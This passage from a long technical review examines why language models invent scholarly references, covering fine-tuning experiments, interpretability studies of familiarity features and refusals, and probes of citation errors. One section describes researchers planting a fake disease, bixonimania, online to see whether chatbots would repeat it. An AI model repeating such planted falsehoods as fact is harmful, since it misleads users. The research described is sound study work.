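| Training set | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
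|---|---|---|
| Half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The drop was steepest on facts the model had known best. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly when choosing its most likely answer, the accuracy of the version trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the number of unknown answers learned.

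Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early or removing the unknown questions largely prevented the decline. They also changed the answers to the unknown questions to "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. It therefore answered about 36 per cent of all the test questions correctly, compared with 43 per cent before the change, so it had also begun to decline some questions it could have answered.

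In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three open models. The main one was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Its accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 new facts. When they trained the model only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent.

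They also propose a different explanation, that new facts overwrite similar old ones. To test it, they taught the model the countries of imaginary places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes. If fine-tuning simply taught a habit of guessing, both kinds should have done similar harm. With 10,000 facts and names of intermediate realism, the damage was greater the more the model's representations of the new names resembled those of real cities.

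This is good evidence that interference causes much of the damage, but it doesn't rule out a learned habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions that the model had previously got right, but a habit of guessing would matter most for questions it could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues had also found that learning unknown facts of one kind, such as locations, reduced accuracy on other kinds, such as who founded a company. The drop was smaller than on questions similar to the new facts, as expected if interference is the cause, but it suggests that the harm can spread beyond closely related facts.

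Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with self-distillation, which penalises a model during fine-tuning if its token probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. Accuracy on old facts dropped by about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. With 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation.

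None of these experiments used references, but they suggest that fine-tuning a model on expert answers full of papers it doesn't know could worsen its recall of other papers. Scholarly references might be especially vulnerable because their surnames, titles and journal names are so similar. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on unfamiliar references and count how many others it then invents or gets wrong.

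### Invented references as training data

Later models could also use the invented references in published papers as evidence, because developers may train models on those papers and search tools may retrieve them.

The clearest demonstration of something similar is bixonimania, a made-up disease in which screens supposedly discolour the eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented it to see whether language models would filter out false information. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The preprints' lead author has a name that translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements mention the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers included the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

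In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these responses answered questions that described symptoms without naming the disease. Several scientists also cited the fake papers, presumably without reading them, and the journal *Cureus* retracted one of the citing articles in March 2026.

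Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data shape a model's answers, but the chatbots that described the invented disease in April 2024 had probably found it through web search. The first blog post had appeared only in mid-March and the first paper appeared in late April, while developers usually need months to train and release a model. The experiment therefore demonstrates that a chatbot can repeat a falsehood soon after someone plants it online, but it is weaker evidence that models learn such falsehoods in training.

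It also differs from invented references, because the bixonimania papers existed, though their contents were false. A model or search tool can usually find an invented reference only in another paper's bibliography.

Nobody appears to have traced a chatbot's false citation back to an invented reference in its training data. Most invented references are probably too rare for a model to learn. Models seldom repeat the same invention when asked again, so a typical one might appear in only one paper. Huang and colleagues found that a model retains very little of a passage it was trained on only once. A model is more likely to learn errors that people copy from each other, such as the wrong title for *AugMix* that Xu and colleagues found in 16 papers.

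*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is probably among the invented references that appear most often in recent models' training data, because many articles and court decisions have discussed it since 2023. Nearly all of them explain that the case is fake, so a model can learn the warning along with the citation. But an invented reference in an ordinary bibliography comes with no warning.

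## How a model decides whether it knows a person or a paper

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, who is less well known, it replied that it could not confidently name one. They traced the difference to features that respond to familiar names. Later experiments on other models support parts of this explanation and cast doubt on others.

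### Sparse autoencoders

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers in each hidden state. Features share these numbers, so usually no single number stands for a feature such as "basketball" or "familiar name".

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to break a hidden state down into a few recognisable parts. It works in two steps:

a = f(xW + b)

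x ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here x is the hidden state, and each d is the direction of one feature. The matching a is the feature's activation, which is how strongly it is present. W, b, c and the directions are all learned in training. The list of features is much longer than the hidden state, but the function f sets every activation below a threshold to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Training minimises

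(reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features)

where λ sets how heavily each extra feature counts.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the state as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. Both are exact, but the penalty is lower for the third direction alone because that uses only one feature. If that feature is active mainly in text about basketball, researchers will call it a basketball feature.

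Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, so the names are interpretations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on using these features to control models, cautions that the list of learned features may be incomplete.

To find out what a feature does, researchers can steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

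new x = x + αd

If a positive α makes the model decline questions it would otherwise answer, the direction can cause refusals. It is harder to establish whether the direction causes refusals when the model runs normally.

### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognises what a question is about. They collected 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are rough, because a model can sometimes correctly guess an attribute of an unfamiliar entity.

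They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of a known name and of an unknown one:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active on 80 per cent of known players and 10 per cent of unknown players scores 0.80 minus 0.10, or 0.70. To find features for unknown entities, they subtracted the known share from the unknown share. They scored each feature on each of the four types of entity and chose the features whose lowest score was highest, which ruled out any that worked only for, say, basketball players. The best features were in the middle layers.

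In Gemma 2 2B, the top unknown-entity feature was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The known-entity feature was active on their real counterparts. These features are useful but imperfect detectors. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested them on 800 entities and got separation scores of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

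Ferrando and colleagues tested steering on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model refused to answer some of them. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100 per cent for all four types of entity, and also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Refusals also fell sharply when the team altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction.

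The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training reused a familiarity signal that pretraining had produced.

The effect depends on how strongly the model is steered, however. The unsteered model answered Berlin when asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born. With α at 200, 300 or 400, it replied that it lacked the information. At 500 it began describing him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his name to "Leo Barnhart". The main experiments used values between 400 and 550, which add a vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

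The features also affect recall. Attention heads are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Gemma completes a fact, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads then extract an attribute, such as a song's artist, and carry it to the position where the answer begins. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. A familiarity signal may influence both whether the model tries to answer and how well it retrieves the answer.

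Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects on refusals in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed this only a little. A model can thus have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer that it knows the name, which may partly explain ChatGPT's repeated replies to Schwartz that *Varghese* was real.

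### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied how such features interact in a larger commercial model. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributed to a particular token, either directly or through other features.

Their first example was Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball", as one would expect from pretraining. When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

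The graph for the start of that apology shows two competing pathways. Features related to sport made the model more likely to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect and led it to apologise. These features are generally active when the assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. They received input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model seems to decline by default. The words "Michael Batkin" also activated "unknown name" features, which made an apology more likely still.

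The model can answer only if something switches this default off. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". This time the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, because features representing Jordan had activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed them.

The team tested this by changing the activations of the "known answer" features. When they strengthened these features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened them on the Jordan question, it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Changing these features alone could produce an invented answer or remove a correct one.

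### The Karpathy case

Asked for a paper by Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real but Karpathy did not write it, so a full citation listing him as its author would be a corrupted reference, not a fabricated one. Lindsey and colleagues consider the answer a reasonable guess once the model has committed to answering, because it links a well-known deep learning researcher to a well-known deep learning paper. They wanted to know why the model had not declined to answer.

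The team started with Batson, for whom the model had apologized. The graph looked much like the one for Batkin. "Can't answer" features promoted the apology, two features for unknown names were active, and the "known answer" features were inactive. When the team switched on the "known answer" features, the other two groups weakened and the model made up a paper for Batson. The effect grew as they increased the activation.

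On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan example were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. They suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the team substantially weakened the "known" features, the suppressed features became more active, and eventually the model declined to name a paper.

A simple sum illustrates the explanation. The model answers when the total is negative. The responses below are real, but the numbers are invented.

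| Question | Default | Unfamiliar name | Familiar name | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | +4 | +2 | 0 | 6 | Declines |
| Michael Jordan's sport | +4 | 0 | −9 | −5 | "Basketball" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | +4 | +2 | 0 | 6 | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | +4 | 0 | −5 | −1 | Names a paper he did not write |

This sum doesn't depend on whether the model has recalled a paper. That is harmless for Jordan, because almost any text that makes his name familiar also mentions basketball. It can cause harm when the name is an author's, because a model may learn the name without learning the titles of the author's papers, as with the hydrologist imagined in the previous section. The familiar name would then suppress a refusal, and the model would have to produce a title it had never learned.

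Lindsey and colleagues write that "perhaps" the model recognised Karpathy's name without knowing the answer. They did not test whether it knew any of his papers. He was the first author of a 2014 paper, "Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks", and the model may have stored that title and confused it with the similar, much more famous one. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. If that happened here, the "known answer" features would have correctly indicated that the model had an answer, and the error would lie in retrieving it.

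### Recognising a name and recalling a fact

Models often know some facts about an entity and not others. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) built a similar set of players, films, cities and songs for *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*. Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact but failed to recall at least one other for 1,865 of 3,669 entities (51 per cent). Their standard for recall was generous and mainly required the correct tokens to be among the model's 500 most likely.

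Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, even if it got the rest wrong. Their features separate names the model can recall something about from names it can recall nothing about. But a request for a citation depends on one particular fact, which the model may get wrong even when the entity counts as known.

Che and Li tested whether the known-entity feature helps a model recall facts. They asked Gemma 2 2B about the same entity under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one produced nearly the same gain, 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the known-entity feature had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). The information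 that raised accuracy was in the hidden state, but not in that feature.

Models seem to have some signals about whether they know individual facts. Tamoyan and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether Gemma 2 2B would recall a particular fact, and it was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for guessing. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma model that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause remained under investigation. They excluded questions that the model declined to answer, so the feature's activity had not stopped the model from giving any of these wrong answers.

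### Does the model use these features?

Some of Lindsey and colleagues' results did not fit their explanation. The "unknown name" features should promote refusal, but activating them on the Michael Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline. The researchers also had to make changes to features that were large compared with the original activations to see interesting effects. They conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism.

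Large changes can push a model into states that no real question would produce, and it might then refuse for reasons unrelated to its normal behaviour. Che and Li examined this in Gemma 2 2B, using the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and refusals rose from 33 to 79 per cent. They then set the unknown-entity feature, only at the entity's last token, to a high value that it reaches on real questions. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting the feature at the same token to the far higher value that steering produces raised refusals by 12 points.

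Che and Li's other test used pairs of similar questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown one. Gemma declined to answer the unknown one 27.7 percentage points more often. They copied a feature's value from the unknown question to the known one and measured how much of that gap this reproduced. They also copied the value the other way and measured how much of the gap this removed. Besides the two features, they tested the direction between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities, in both Gemma and Llama.

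| What they copied | Gap that appeared (unknown to known) | Gap that disappeared (known to unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Overall direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Overall direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

The unknown-entity feature accounted for about 3 of the 27.7 points, and none of the results for the two single features was clearly different from zero. The method can detect larger effects, since a set of 147 features that help a small model choose between "is" and "are" reproduced about 95 per cent of the difference they were meant to explain.

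The results for the overall directions suggest that familiarity matters for refusal, but the information is spread across more than one feature. In Llama, adding the direction was nearly enough to produce the extra refusals, but removing it had little effect. Other parts of the model may carry the same information or compensate for its removal.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and things and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two perfectly, yet the model made up an answer to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented ones. Some features are active on unrecognised names, but strengthening one of them up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer. The direction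 that best revealed an invented name was about 83 degrees from the direction that produced refusals, so shifting the model's activations along one hardly shifts them along the other.

The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are close to perpendicular. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle did not predict whether a behaviour could be steered. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle and refused every question about an invented entity. Their samples were also small, and a name like "Norlandia" sounds invented, so it is easier to detect than a plausible title for a paper. The failed attempt to steer with a single feature is more informative and agrees with Che and Li's results.

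The strongest evidence for a causal role comes from a newer model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Gemma 4 12B in Polish about athletes who were well known, obscure or invented. He steered with the average difference between familiar and unfamiliar names instead of a single feature. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing towards "familiar" reduced refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and often made the output nonsensical. There were only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka steered at every token, so he does not claim to have shown that the model's own familiarity signal normally controls its refusals.

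Together, these experiments make it likely that a familiarity signal influences refusal in some models, but the features researchers have labelled explain little of the refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are not public.

### Models that answer by default

Claude tends to decline unless something stops it, but not all models do. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 153 asked about obscure facts from before the model's training ended, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model declined none of the 153 and got about two-thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training, nearly all of which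 mentioned a year. The model seems to have learned to decline when a question mentions a recent date, and to attempt everything else.

Kazei found a direction that made this model begin its answer with the words of a refusal, but found no feature that represented making something up. Inventing an answer looked like the ordinary process of answering, with a fact missing. Steering could make most wrong answers start as refusals, but the whole response was a refusal in only about a third of cases. In the rest, the model went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to begin with the same word worked equally well.

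Brzezinka found an even sharper contrast between models when he tested four of them on Polish people and cities. A probe could tell real names from invented ones in all four, but only Gemma 4 12B ever declined to answer. Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen3 14B each gave 1,600 answers, a quarter of them about invented names. Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity. It declined 52 to 64 per cent of the time on real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 per cent of the time on cities, which suggests that it is especially cautious about biographies.

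Models with similar knowledge can therefore give very different numbers of false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the entity's description in 38.8 per cent of their responses. Llama hallucinated in 30.0 per cent of its responses and refused in about 31 per cent, while Gemma hallucinated in 58.7 per cent and refused in about 3 per cent. Kazei notes that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise people's names, reports a similar difference between models. Overall, models declined more often for groups of people they seldom recognised, but some always wrote a confident biography.

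Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind this choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the likeliest token that would begin an answer with its score for the likeliest token that would begin a refusal:

margin = best answering score − best declining score

A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did 97.6 per cent of the time. On questions with no answer, the margin was still positive in 27 per cent of cases on average, from 11 per cent in the best model to 41 per cent in the worst.

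In these models, components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, and components that favoured declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Even making the declining components 1,000 times stronger hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku has almost the reverse order, with a tendency to decline that is present from the start and that recognition overrides. But Nguyen and colleagues also used different kinds of questions, with no definite answer or with passages that lacked the necessary information, so most of their results don't concern unfamiliar names.

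A model can also be inclined to decline a question for reasons other than ignorance. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe a Claude model playing a small child. The role strengthened an "I don't know" feature, even though the model could answer correctly when it was not pretending.

### Requests for references and quotations

The Karpathy and Batson questions name an author, but many requests for references name only a topic. Schwartz, for example, asked ChatGPT for cases on a legal question without naming any judge or party. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics can suppress refusal as familiar names do, but their examples don't test this. The models that Smith and colleagues tested almost never declined, even on topics with a few dozen publications. The prompt discouraged refusals, but the result still suggests that an unfamiliar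 topic is much less likely to make a model decline than an unfamiliar name is.

Familiarity explains why a model answers, but not which details it invents. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace how Claude chose the ImageNet paper over other well-known papers in Karpathy's field. The choice of title, co-authors and journal probably depends on the associations and regularities described in earlier sections.

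None of these studies tested quotations. If the same explanation applies, models should be especially likely to invent quotations for well-known people, because recognising the speaker's name suppresses a refusal, while learning the exact words takes far more exposure. The misquotations in Rosenbaum's book are hardly evidence for this, because most of the people misquoted are well known in their fields, but so are most people whom authors want to quote. A better test would be to ask a model without web search for a sentence from each of several hundred authors, ranging from famous to invented, and record how often it declines, quotes correctly or makes something up. If familiarity works as Lindsey and colleagues propose, invented quotations should be most common for authors whose names the model recognises but whose sentences it has rarely seen.

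## What can be read inside a model while it writes a reference

Researchers can test whether a model has stored a paper by asking about it several times and comparing the answers. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also look for signs of error in its hidden states. Both methods identify invented references far better than chance, but it is less clear what they measure.

### Asking the same question several times

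In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) questioned six models about titles the models had produced themselves. They picked 200 topics from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for five titles per topic. They counted a title as real if a web search for its exact words returned anything. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8 per cent of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6 per cent, and Meta's Llama 2 models between 66 and 77 per cent.

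The team then tried direct and indirect questions. For the direct kind, they asked the model ten times whether the title existed and recorded the share of answers containing "yes". For the indirect kind, they asked in three separate sessions who had written the work, then had the same model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. They took the idea from detectives, who ask witnesses open questions separately because people who saw nothing can more easily agree on a "yes" than on a description. In one example, a model gave four authors for "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" in one session and three completely different ones in another.

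A common measure of such detectors is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen invented reference higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On GPT-4's titles, the indirect questions reached 0.878 and the best direct question reached 0.887. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two worked best for every model. Neither kind of question worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models.

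Consistency is an imperfect test of whether a reference is real. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named the same two authors all three times because the title resembled a famous textbook they wrote, *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model may also have learned a real title without its authors, and so might name different ones each time. This could be a serious problem for obscure papers, because models need less exposure to learn a title than to learn a full list of authors.

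Later tests support part of the method. In the audits by Naser and by Xu and colleagues, references that recurred when the researchers repeated a request were more often real. But direct questions did worse than chance in Xu and colleagues' test, and a different cut-off could not fix that, because the models accepted invalid references more often than valid ones. This test differed in several ways from the one by Agrawal and colleagues, who notably had each model judge only its own titles, without web search. The models Agrawal and colleagues used are also long out of date, so 0.887 does not indicate what a current model would score.

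### Errors field by field

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of a reference go wrong and then searched inside a model for the causes. They asked nine open models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, to give references from memory on 50 computer science topics. Each prompt asked for 5, 10 or 15 references in one of eight citation styles, which gave about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all. Software checked each field against OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works, and GPT-5.4-mini searched the web to settle doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93 per cent of them.

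The table shows the share of correct entries when the prompt asked for 15 references. The "distilled" models are versions of Qwen2.5 further trained on the written-out reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.1% | 29.1% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 3.4% | 10.9% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
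| Mistral Small 24B | 8.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 25.5% | 20.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 38.6% | 53.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 13.3% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 3.0% |

Authors were the least accurate field for all nine models and all three list lengths, probably in part because an author field contains several names and all of them have to be right.

Oddly, Qwen2.5 32B got more DOIs right than titles. Chen and colleagues suggest that it memorised an unusually large number of identifiers, but the checking procedure may also explain the result. When a reference had a DOI, the software looked that up first and compared the other fields with whatever paper it found. A DOI belonging to an unrelated paper could therefore pass as correct while the title and authors failed. Most of the DOIs that Linardon and colleagues found on invented references belonged to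 unrelated papers. The web search in the second stage may have caught such cases, but the DOI figures deserve some caution.

The error rate for each field varied by less than four percentage points across the eight citation styles, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This result is weaker than it looks because the models had to return every reference as the same five labelled fields, whatever style the prompt named. They never had to write a reference in the order and punctuation of APA or IEEE.

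The first two references in an answer were also noticeably more accurate than the third, and the error rate stayed roughly level from there. The best-memorized papers seem to come first and run out quickly. This could explain why Xu and colleagues saw no consistent effect when they raised the number of references from 10 to 20 or 30, since nearly all the references in lists of those lengths come after the first two.

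Ordinary chat training barely changed recall. In lists of 15, a base version of Qwen3 got 2.3 per cent of whole references right, and its chat version got 3.1 per cent. The reasoning-distilled models did worse than their counterparts on whole references and especially on DOIs. In Chen and colleagues' figures, the distilled 32B model is slightly ahead on authors, and in lists of five it leads on both authors and years, although they write that it trails on every field. The decline is much clearer in the 14B model. The distilled models' weaker recall fits the fine-tuning experiments of Gekhman and Kaplan, in which further training weakened a model's recall of what it already knew, but Chen and colleagues did not test why these models got worse.

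### Probes for wrong authors, titles and years

To look for signs of these errors, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B, their most accurate model. They wrote out each finished reference with a tag before and after every field, ran it through the model again, and collected the hidden state of every token inside each field. For each field and layer they trained a separate probe:

probability that the field is wrong = σ(w · h + b)

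Here h is the hidden state of one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The training and testing topics were different, so a probe could not succeed by learning which topics the model handled poorly.

Probes trained to detect errors in one field of a reference, such as the author or title, did so with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92. When Chen and colleagues applied a probe trained on one field to another, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They conclude that the model represents a wrong author and a wrong title in different ways. Probes transferred noticeably better between fields in Mistral Small 24B, however, so not all models separate the fields this clearly.

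Poor transfer could also have a simpler cause, which is that author fields contain names and year fields contain digits. What a probe learns about which names tend to be wrong would not help it judge digits, even if errors in both fields share some other signal.

The results for individual layers suggest that the probes rely partly on surface features like these. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUC of 0.830, and got worse in deeper layers. A hidden state that early in the network mostly reflects the token itself and its neighbours, so a probe there might do well just by learning, for example, that the model is more often wrong about recent years. The author probe scored 0.892 even at its lowest point, layer 8, and rose to 0.935 at layer 46. That rise is better evidence that the middle layers add some of the model's knowledge of who wrote what.

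In his audit, Naser trained a classifier on the text of references alone, without a database or hidden states. It distinguished references that had passed his checks from those that had failed, with an AUC of 0.876, or 0.834 on models it had not seen in training. The probing study used different models and definitions, and Naser's classifier judged whole references. Still, a detector that uses only text can come close to one that uses hidden states, so a high AUC does not by itself show that a probe has found knowledge in the model that the text doesn't reveal.

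The design also can't show when an error arose. Chen and colleagues ask whether a false detail is already determined before the model writes anything. But each hidden state they used comes from a token the model has already written, so the probe for a wrong surname has access to the surname. Answering their question would require probing the model at the last token before the author field begins. Tamoyan and colleagues' probe comes closer, since it predicts whether a model will recall a fact, but the facts were about players, films, cities and songs.

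### Neurons linked to each field

Chen and colleagues next looked for the individual neurons behind the errors. Each layer of Qwen2.5 32B contains 27,648 neurons, which are small units that each compute one number, the activation, and add a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output in proportion to it. With 64 layers, that makes 1,769,472 neurons. The team measured how much each one contributed with a ratio known as CETT:

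CETT = |activation| × length of the neuron's fixed list ÷ length of the layer's whole output

"Length" here is the geometric length of a vector. If a neuron has an activation of 0.5, its fixed list has length 4, and the layer's output has length 20, then its CETT is 0.5 × 4 ÷ 20 = 0.1. The ratio matters because a neuron with a large activation may still add very little to the output.

For each field, they averaged every neuron's CETT over the tokens of that field and trained a classifier to predict errors from the 1.77 million averages. The training penalised the classifier for using many neurons, so most of the weights fell to zero. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that the classifier selected in more than 60 per cent of the runs and whose larger contributions went with more errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51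 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the test, so the selection was not just noise. The author neurons were mostly in the middle third of the layers and the DOI neurons in the first third.

They then multiplied the activations of these neurons by a constant while the model wrote new references. A constant of 0 switches a neuron off, and a constant of 4 quadruples its contribution. As a control, they switched off equal numbers of random neurons. The table gives the accuracy of the field that each set of neurons belongs to.

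| Field | Unchanged | Neurons off | Random neurons off | Neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

The numbers are much too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusions that the neurons cause errors and that suppressing them could reduce citation hallucination without any outside source.

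Each condition used ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt, or about 100 references, so the gains for titles and authors were about six references each. Two unrelated samples of 100 references would differ by at least six percentage points by chance about three times in ten. The samples here are related, because the prompts were the same, but references within a list are also unlikely to be independent. Suppression lowered accuracy for years and venues and made almost no difference for DOIs.

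The comparison with random neurons looks better, mainly because switching off random neurons did so much harm. It cut title accuracy by 16 points, which accounts for most of the 23-point gap between the two conditions for titles. A loss that large is surprising from at most a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million. The statistical test for the comparison gave p = 0.062. The venue result was set aside as a tie, which left only four differences, and 0.062 is the lowest value the test can give for four. The test therefore could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, however large those four differences were.

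Amplifying the neurons had larger effects, and accuracy fell in all five targeted fields. Chen and colleagues regard this as their clearest causal evidence. But they did not amplify random neurons for comparison, and making any few hundred neurons four times as strong might damage the output. Amplifying the title neurons, for example, also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4 per cent.

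The effects also weren't limited to the field whose neurons were changed. Amplifying the DOI neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7 per cent, the same as suppressing the author neurons did, and raised accuracy by 9 points for years and 11 points for venues. If those changes are noise, the smaller gains from suppression might be noise too.

### H-Neurons and a challenge to them

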